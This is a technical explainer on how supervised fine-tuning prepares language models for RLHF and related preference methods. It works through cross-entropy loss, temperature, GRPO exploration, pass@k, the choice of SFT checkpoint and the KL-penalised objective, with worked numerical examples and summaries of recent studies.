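# Supervised fine-tuning as the starting point for RLHF and preference optimisation, and why its outputs are uneven

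## From a pretrained model to preference training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on example answers so that it produces similar ones. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and before preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and developers shift the model towards the better ones. ChatGPT was trained in this sequence. Preference training starts from the SFT model, which also serves as the fixed reference for measuring how far that training has moved the model. The SFT model's answers are uneven. Some are clear, short and right, while others ramble, confuse the reader or state falsehoods, and two answers to the same question can differ in all of these ways.

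### What a base model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of real text sets these parameters so that the model gives such text a high probability. The result is a base model.

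Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge. Sharma's Stanford lecture *The Post-Training Frontier* lists blanks that pretraining teaches a model to fill: the Californian city that is home to Stanford University, the pronoun in a sentence about a woman glancing over her shoulder, and the verdict on a film whose best part was the popcorn. But the training objective does not specifically reward answering questions. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, by other questions on a quiz sheet, or by forum replies from people who don't know the answer. A base model gives some probability to all of these continuations.

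A pretrained model may respond to the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then the same question about Italy. This example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book. Even when the model does answer, it may keep generating text afterwards. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

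The contrast is less stark than it used to be. According to the same lecture, base models are becoming more flexible, thanks to better data mixtures and to midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on higher-quality text. A user can also get answers from a base model by putting a few worked examples before the question, but developers want a model that answers without them.

### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

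SFT trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers written by a person or another model. According to the RLHF Book, human-written sets of only about 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT appeared. Large sets of model-written answers now work better on most tasks, and returns diminish quickly beyond about a million prompts.

The developers first put every demonstration into a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special marker tokens show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. When someone later asks the model a question, the software puts it into the same template and ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model is still continuing a text, but after SFT the likely continuation is an answer.

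Training then raises the probability of the example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ drawn from the set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, the loss (the quantity that training makes smaller) is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the demonstrations, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

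Suppose an example answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43. At each position, the model predicts from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. The loss depends only on the probability it gives to the demonstration's next token.

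Pretraining applies the same loss to every token, whereas SFT normally excludes the prompt. As Lambert shows in *Course Prereqs*, the training code multiplies each token's term by a mask, which is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for tokens of the prompt. The model still uses the prompt to make every prediction, but it isn't trained to predict the prompt itself. In a conversation of several turns, developers compute the loss on either all the assistant's messages or only the last one. The loss usually also includes the marker that ends the answer, which is easy to overlook. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on building language models, points out that this token teaches the model when to stop.

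SFT updates the model in smaller steps than pretraining does. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, used a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times smaller. The RLHF Book explains that SFT uses small datasets and batches, and that large steps could damage a model that is already good.

An exercise in the book shows how quickly SFT takes effect. It fine-tunes the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, one of the small human-written datasets, and prints the model's answers to the same prompts every 50 steps. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers concisely and stops. This is a classroom demonstration on a small model, and it tests the form of the answers more than their accuracy, but it gives a fair idea of what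 SFT does first.

### Sampling, temperature and an uneven model

An SFT model defines a distribution over answers, and something still has to pick one. The usual method is sampling: the software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the end marker comes up. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draws are. If $z_v$ is the model's raw score for token $v$, the software draws that token with probability

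$$P_T(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T=1$ these are the model's own probabilities. Take three candidate tokens at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T=0.5$ they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T=2$ they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. "Temperature zero" means always taking the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. It gives the same answer every time, though not always the most probable answer overall, since a token that looks best now can lead into a poor sentence.

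The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which an SFT model can give only four answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?"

| Answer | What it is like | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clear and correct: air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches us from all over the sky | 0.40 |
| B | Correct but padded: the same explanation inside three paragraphs of preamble and repetition | 0.30 |
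| C | Confusing: talk of wavelengths and sunsets in an order that no newcomer could follow | 0.20 |
| D | Fluent but wrong: the sky is blue because it reflects the oceans | 0.10 |

A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts, so each row is better read as a family of similar answers. Someone has a four in ten chance of getting the clear and correct answer on any one try, and will see all four kinds of answer after asking enough times. This variation in clarity, length and correctness among answers to the same prompt is called unevenness between samples, and it comes entirely from random sampling.

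Outputs are uneven between prompts when the model's distribution over answers is better for some prompts than for others. The same model might give a clear and correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" with probability 0.95, and to "Why does a mirror swap left and right?" with probability 0.05. Sampling at temperature zero removes the variation between samples, but the model may still always answer the France question well and the mirror question badly. At a higher temperature, a reader who tries each prompt once cannot tell whether a bad answer was an unlucky draw or the model's normal response.

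### From comparisons to a trained policy

Preference training is meant to move probability from answers like C and D to answers like A. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and unusually well-documented case. The team at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using summaries written by the posters themselves as demonstrations. The filtered dataset contained 123,169 posts. After SFT on these demonstrations, the team worked through a loop of three steps.

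First the team collected preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label saying which is better. For each post they drew summaries from several sources, including the SFT model, the policy then in training and the original human summary, and hired labellers chose the better of two. Marks out of ten would give more information than comparisons, but Sharma says people's marks are noisy and poorly calibrated. One person might give a summary of an earthquake report 4.1 and another might give it 6.6, while both could agree that it is worse than a rival. Comparisons are noisy too. When Stiennon and colleagues checked, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

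The second step turns the comparisons into a score. A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a number, $r(x,y)$. The team built theirs from the SFT model, adding a new output layer that yields a single value in place of next-token probabilities. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

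The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Training the reward model minimises $-\log\sigma$ of the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. The loss is 0.31 for a pair ranked correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair ranked the wrong way round by one point.

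In the third step, reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Cross-entropy doesn't work here because there is no example answer to copy, only a score for each finished answer. Instead, the policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the answer more probable if the score was good and less probable if it was poor. The team used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), with a penalty, subtracted from the score, for drifting away from the SFT model.

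People preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. Part of the advantage came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. The team estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters.

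As Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Its loss still compares the policy with a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. Here, "preference optimisation" means RLHF, DPO and related methods.

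### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Both methods need a measure of the distance between the policy in training and the model it came from. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $Q$ be the SFT model from the sky example, with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and let $P$ be a policy that preference training has moved to 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Answer A contributes 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.40), or 0.392. The probabilities of the other three answers have each halved, so together they contribute 0.30 × ln(0.5), or −0.208. The KL divergence is therefore about 0.18. For a policy that gave answer A every time, it would be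 ln(1/0.40), or about 0.92.

The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result only from 0.18 to 0.19 in the first case, but makes it infinite in the second, because the SFT model sometimes produces answers that the new policy never would. Real models can produce too many possible texts to sum over, so trainers estimate the KL divergence from the answers the policy already generates during training, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

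### The jobs of one checkpoint

SFT produces a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's parameters. Preference training uses this checkpoint as its starting policy, because trial and error can only reinforce good answers that the model already produces occasionally. Developers also freeze a second copy as the reference policy. Preference training measures how far the model departs from this reference and usually penalises the departure.

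The SFT model usually also generates the answers that people compare, so its unevenness determines which answers they can choose between. In the sky example, two independent draws give the same answer 30% of the time, which leaves no preference to learn from, and pair the clear answer A with the false answer D only 8% of the time. However, Stiennon and colleagues also included summaries from other sources, and Lambert notes that DPO often trains on answers that other models wrote.

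## The SFT model as the starting policy

In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy learns only from the scores of answers it has sampled itself, so training can't directly make an answer more likely if the policy never samples it. In the sky example, RL can shift probability from the padded answer B to the clear answer A because the SFT model already gives A four times in ten. If the model gave A only once in a million tries, RL would in practice only shift probability among B, C and D.

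The exploration argument for SFT is that the model has to produce good answers often enough for RL to find them. Most of the evidence comes from RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem, because successes there are easy to count.

### Groups with nothing to compare

The argument is easiest to follow in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning models. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one question, collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and turns each reward into an advantage:

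$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so training code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The rewards provide no gradient for adjusting the parameters, so the policy learns nothing about the problem and the computing time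 is wasted, though a KL penalty may still pull the policy towards its reference.

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. For the rewards to differ, the group must also contain at least one wrong answer.

| Chance of a correct answer on one attempt | Group of 8 contains a correct answer | Group of 8 contains both right and wrong answers |
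|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 34% |

At a 0.1% success rate, the developers would have to sample about 125 groups of eight answers, on average, to see one success. At 10%, more than half of the groups include a success. So a round of SFT that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10% makes each group about 70 times as likely to provide a useful training signal. Larger groups help much less. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question, but at a 0.1% success rate, only 1.6% of groups that size would include a success.

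Engineers can easily miss this failure during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, warns that a run with no successes looks identical to a slow start. It recommends picking a task the model already solves sometimes, beginning with easy problems, and checking that the rewards in early groups vary.

RLHF is less prone to this failure because a reward model gives graded scores, and eight answers rarely tie. But training can't reinforce a good answer that the policy didn't sample. If all eight answers confuse the reader, training will still reinforce whichever one the reward model scores highest. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it can turn small differences between eight bad answers into large advantages.

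### Unevenness as raw material

RL relies on the same variation that makes an SFT model frustrating to use. In the sky example, four independent draws contain at least one copy of answer A with probability $1-0.6^4$, or 87%. Suppose a reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A single draw scores 2.0 on average, while the best of four scores about 2.86. Training can use that difference, which would disappear if the model always gave answer B.

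Meta's developers measured the same difference when they trained Llama 2, a family of chat models from 2023. They sampled up to 100 answers to each training prompt, scored them with a reward model, and compared the highest score with the median. As the number of answers grew, the highest score kept rising while the median stayed flat. This gap indicates how much the model could gain from learning its own best answers. The developers then trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, a method called rejection sampling. They used only this method for the earlier RLHF versions of Llama 2 and later followed it with PPO.

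The gap is an optimistic estimate because a reward model scored the answers rather than people. Drawing more answers raises the chance of getting an excellent one, but also of getting one that the reward model overrates.

Greedy decoding would give the same answer every time, leaving nothing to compare, so developers sample at a higher temperature. The best temperature changes during training. When Llama 2's developers sampled 10 to 100 answers from a model already trained with RLHF, the best answer scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3.

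Unevenness between prompts is less useful, because RL learns fastest from prompts that the model answers inconsistently. The model answers the earlier questions about France and mirrors well 95% and 5% of the time, respectively. If only good answers earn a reward, a group of eight answers to either question contains both rewarded and unrewarded answers just 34% of the time. Most of the France groups contain only good answers, and most of the mirror groups contain only bad ones. For the sky question, which the model answers well 40% of the time, 98% of groups are mixed.

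### Coverage and pass@k

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how many problems the model can solve occasionally. Coverage is the extent to which a policy gives non-negligible probability to good answers. Researchers usually estimate it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so average accuracy is pass@1.

Sampling exactly $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually sample a larger number, $n$, and count the correct ones, $c$. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, use this formula:

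$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over problems. If two of ten answers are correct, pass@1 for that problem is 20% and pass@4 is 67%.

A model with lower accuracy can be the better starting policy for RL. On a test with one easy and one hard problem, a heavily trained model might solve the easy problem every time and the hard one once in 10,000 attempts, while a lightly trained model solves the easy problem 80% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. The heavily trained model scores higher on pass@1, at 50% to 45%, but on pass@64 it still scores about 50%, while the lightly trained model scores 99.9%. If RL samples eight attempts per problem, the heavily trained model gives it almost nothing to learn from, because the attempts at each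 problem are nearly always all right or all wrong. The lightly trained model produces a mix of right and wrong answers in 83% of groups on the easy problem and 57% on the hard one.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the exploration argument with a task simple enough to control completely. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem requires two to four operations and uses both kinds. Qu first taught three small language models the operations separately, then gave some copies 100 or 300 demonstrations of combined problems. She sampled 64 answers to each of 150 held-out problems, then trained every copy with the same GRPO procedure.

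| Model | Demonstrations of combined problems | pass@1 before RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
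| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% |

All three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly on its own. Without demonstrations of problems that combined operations, none of them solved any test problems in 9,600 attempts, and RL did not improve the two Qwen models. Training on a hundred demonstrations produced a few successes, and RL then increased the success rate.

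Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before RL. Those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to take the model from no observed successes on the held-out test to 47.6%. So pass@64 on a held-out test can miss successes that RL will come across in training. Any one RL update can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, but all prompts share the same parameters, so a success on one problem can raise the chance of success on others.

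A high pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. If a problem has only a few possible answers, the model may guess the right one in 64 attempts, and it can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes. Her experiments used toy problems and models with fewer than two billion parameters, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular threshold.

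### Whether SFT has to come first

DeepSeek tested the exploration argument at a far larger scale by leaving SFT out. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with a simple prompt template that asked for reasoning followed by an answer. The developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model's exploration. The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because the base model could already solve 15.6% of such problems, RL had many successes to reinforce from the start.

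R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. RL on checkable problems also did little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions. The developers therefore began training the released model, DeepSeek-R1, with SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, which they called cold-start data. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that this step was also meant to reduce instability early in RL. After the first round of RL, the developers ran a second, much larger round of SFT on about 600,000 reasoning examples filtered for correctness and 200,000 other examples. A final round of RL used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness alongside the checkable rewards.

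DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, and found that it slightly lowered performance, though it made the output easier to read. A program that checks only the final answer does not measure the clarity of the text before it, so clarity has to come from the demonstrations or from a separate reward.

Kang and colleagues contrast three positions on using SFT before RL. They cite DeepSeek-R1 for the view that RL needs an initial round of SFT. They paraphrase Meta, in its account of its Llama 4 models, as warning that too much SFT may restrict later RL. They also cite a 2025 study by Hardy Chen and colleagues, who trained models that take images as well as text, for the view that SFT generalises poorly and RL does better without it.

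The case for SFT is strongest when the task demands a strict format or a long series of actions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools over several turns. With RL alone, the reward fell towards zero and stayed there, but when SFT on the task came first, it rose steadily. *ACLArena* (2026) found that RL without SFT on search tasks made a model produce fewer validly formatted answers and run out of space more often. The paper credits SFT with teaching the model the interface and the format, and RL with most of the later gain in ability. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes similar roles for SFT and RL in simulated screen navigation, where an SFT model scored 55% on unfamiliar screens and RL raised the score to 63%.

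There is also good evidence that some models don't need SFT before RL. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. SFT was indispensable for Llama 3.1 8B but largely redundant for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose diagrams matched the descriptions less well after RL if SFT had come first. RL cut the variability of both models' outputs more than sixfold.

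These results conflict less than the three positions suggest. Both Qwen models in Qu's experiment failed without the right demonstrations, as did the Qwen model learning to use tools, so model family doesn't determine whether SFT is needed. That depends on whether the particular model already succeeds sometimes at the particular task, in a form the checking program accepts. If it does, SFT is optional for accuracy and may do harm, though it can still be worthwhile for readability, as DeepSeek found.

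### Why the best SFT score can mislead

Developers who do use SFT have to choose when to stop training. An obvious rule is to start RL from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. This rule is also convenient at large companies, where, according to Kang and colleagues, separate teams often handle SFT and RL, each with its own targets.

Kang and colleagues tested this rule by training hundreds of models and comparing their accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after RL. They started with Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct and the Qwen3-4B base model, and varied the number of demonstrations, the number of epochs (complete passes through the demonstrations) and which examples they used. They then trained the resulting models on mathematics problems with GRPO, and single runs took up to five days. The experiments used more than a million GPU hours (hours of work by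 one specialised processor).

Among the Llama models, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. Extra epochs were one cause of the mismatch between the two. Mistral's SFT accuracy kept improving for up to four epochs, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after two. For Qwen3, SFT raised accuracy well above that of the base model but led to lower accuracy after RL. Training on only the shortest demonstrations also raised SFT accuracy quickly, but without corresponding gains after RL.

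In most of the experiments, two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL, so the lesson isn't simply to do less SFT. Accuracy after SFT was still useful for ranking the models. Its Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship, was between 0.69 and 0.78. That was good enough to weed out poor candidates but less reliable for choosing the best one.

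Pass@64 did better, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.98. So did the SFT loss on demonstrations the model hadn't trained on, with correlations of 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Mistral. This held-out loss was usable only for comparing models trained on the same dataset, because demonstrations from some sources are easier to predict than those from others.

Accuracy can improve while held-out loss gets worse, probably because the model becomes overconfident. With every repetition, SFT shifts more probability onto the exact tokens in the demonstrations, leaving less for other ways of writing a solution. The model may then reach the right answer more often using its most likely approach. But if a held-out demonstration uses a different approach, and the probability of one of its tokens falls from 10% to 0.1%, the loss on that token rises from 2.3 to 6.9. This narrowing also leaves fewer approaches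 for RL to sample on problems where the most likely one fails.

Studies of other tasks found the same pattern:

- In *From SFT to RL* (2026), researchers trained models to find security vulnerabilities in code. RL without SFT did much worse than RL after it. However, a model that had five epochs of SFT before RL ended up 9.1% below one that had three, and its pass@8 dropped sharply.
- For *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), researchers started RL from three checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model, after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. Only the run from epoch 8 succeeded, although the epoch-16 checkpoint had higher pass@1. The researchers think the later checkpoint had begun to copy the quirks of the model that wrote its demonstrations. They also found a mismatch about five times as large between the probabilities in training and those in generation, which makes RL less stable.

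Epoch counts aren't comparable across these studies because the datasets and learning rates differ. Three epochs may be too many in one project and too few in another, so developers have to evaluate their own checkpoints.

OpenAI's early practice seems to point the other way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs, even though the held-out loss began to rise after the first epoch. They continued because further training improved the answers' reward-model scores and human ratings, and they chose the final SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score.

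The two findings are compatible. Ouyang and colleagues judged the SFT model's own answers, not how much RL could improve them. They also trained on human preferences with graded rewards, whereas Kang and colleagues used mathematics problems with a right answer. Kang and colleagues list DPO and other forms of RL as untested, and whether held-out loss would also predict the outcome of RLHF is an open question.

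### Starting from wrong demonstrations

If accuracy after SFT is an unreliable guide, the accuracy of the demonstrations may matter less than developers assume. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested an extreme version of this idea in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with worked solutions.

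The researchers first sorted 601 wrong solutions from a trial run into six common kinds of mistake, such as using the wrong operator, inventing a number or leaving out a step. They then wrote a program to plant these mistakes in correct solutions and carry each one through to the later steps. They varied the kind of mistake, its position (first or last equation), the share of faulty demonstrations (10% to 100%), and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Together with an uncorrupted version, this made 361 SFT datasets. They trained a model on each dataset, then gave every model the same GRPO training on correct problems.

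Their main measure was pass@2 on 1,319 test problems.

| Training before RL | pass@2 after SFT | pass@2 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 35.00% |
| Correct worked solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Entirely corrupted solutions (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight correct sums in the required format | not given here | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums in the required format | not given here | 69.30% |

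SFT on bad solutions made the model much worse, but RL reversed nearly all of the decline. After RL, the model trained on the worst corrupted dataset was less than two percentage points behind the one trained on correct solutions. Across all the datasets, accuracy after SFT had almost no correlation with accuracy after RL, though nearly every model finished near 60%, which left little variation to explain.

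Each demonstration in the eight-example datasets was a simple addition laid out in the required format, and in the wrong version the arithmetic was nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The model could not have learned how to solve word problems from these, only how to write a short piece of reasoning and put the final answer where the checking program would look for it. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a response from SFT and finds the reasoning during RL.

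Part of the benefit of SFT may come from how the answers were marked. The evaluation accepted only answers that followed an exact pattern, and the model that skipped SFT produced poorly formatted solutions. It failed 65% of the problems at pass@2, and some of those failures could be due to formatting. The difference shrank with more attempts. At pass@32, the model without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, and every other starting model scored less than ten points higher. SFT seems to have made the model succeed more often without greatly widening the range of problems it could solve.

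The gap between 69.30% and 60.93% is harder to interpret. Training on wrong sums is unlikely to improve arithmetic more than training on correct ones, and at most of the other dataset sizes the correct sums did as well or better. An eight-point difference from training on two sets of eight trivial examples suggests that chance strongly affects the result of any one run.

The exploration argument helps explain why RL recovered so well. The base model solved about 22% of the problems on a single attempt. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer 86% of the time. The fully corrupted models had a pass@2 of 13.8%. If all the problems were equally hard, that would correspond to about 7% per attempt, and a group of eight would still contain a correct answer 45% of the time. The bad demonstrations made correct answers rarer but didn't eliminate them. On harder problems, where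 correct answers are already rare, the same damage could leave RL with no correct answers to reinforce.

The experiment used one small model on one easy task, as the researchers acknowledge, and its reward couldn't be fooled by a persuasive wrong answer. RLHF lacks that protection. The reward model is often built from the SFT model and trained on its answers, so poor demonstrations can affect the reward model as well as the policy. Labellers may also prefer the fluent but false claim that the sky reflects the oceans to a correct but confusing explanation, and RL would then make the false claim more common.

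### Choosing the checkpoint for RL

SFT followed by RL remains the usual sequence. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that this order typically gives the best results when a reliable reward is available. According to the survey, SFT is essential when the policy doesn't know the task or can't produce enough good answers, but SFT may make the model generalise less well than RL would.

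Researchers now try to prepare the starting checkpoint for RL, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) covers several ways to do this. PEAR reweights individual terms in the SFT loss to account for the difference between copying fixed demonstrations and learning from the model's own answers. Other methods limit how far SFT can change the probability of each token. Rejuvenation tries to repair a model after excessive SFT by blending its parameters with those of the base model and resetting selected neurons. Developers can also leave SFT unchanged and choose among saved checkpoints based on signs of how much each can still learn.

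Another option is to run DPO between SFT and RL. *Olmo 3* (2025) tests this on a seven-billion-parameter model, running 1,000 steps of RL with verifiable rewards from the SFT checkpoint and from a checkpoint that had also been through DPO. Starting from the DPO checkpoint gave better results overall, and starting from the SFT checkpoint was not better on any evaluation.

The size of the DPO model's advantage depended on what RL was training. On AlpacaEval, which compares general chat answers, RL brought no improvement and the DPO model kept its lead. On Omega, a mathematics test that RL directly targeted, the SFT and DPO models ended with about the same score. On AIME 2025, where the DPO model had little room to improve, the SFT model nearly caught up. RL could therefore make up for a weaker start in mathematics, where a program could check the answers, but not in general chat.

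The developers suggest that DPO may have raised pass@k, giving RL more successes to turn into reliable performance. The DPO model had also received more training overall, so the experiment doesn't show that DPO is better than the same amount of extra SFT or RL. The DPO run started from the SFT checkpoint.

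## The SFT model as the reference policy in RLHF

In RLHF, the SFT checkpoint usually serves both as the starting policy, whose weights training changes, and as the frozen reference policy. The starting policy determines which answers RL can find and reinforce. If training could search every possible answer, the choice of starting policy would make no difference, but the reference policy would still matter because it is part of the training objective.

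### The objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for distance from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy loses for moving away from the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training code usually spreads this penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer. The penalty for each token is β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and its log-probability under the reference. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.2, the penalty is β × ln 4, or 1.39β. If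 the policy has made a token less likely, the penalty is negative and increases the reward.

The objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation includes that condition with a multiplier $\lambda$:

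$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\lambda\Big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Rearranging gives $\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the optimal policy:

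$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

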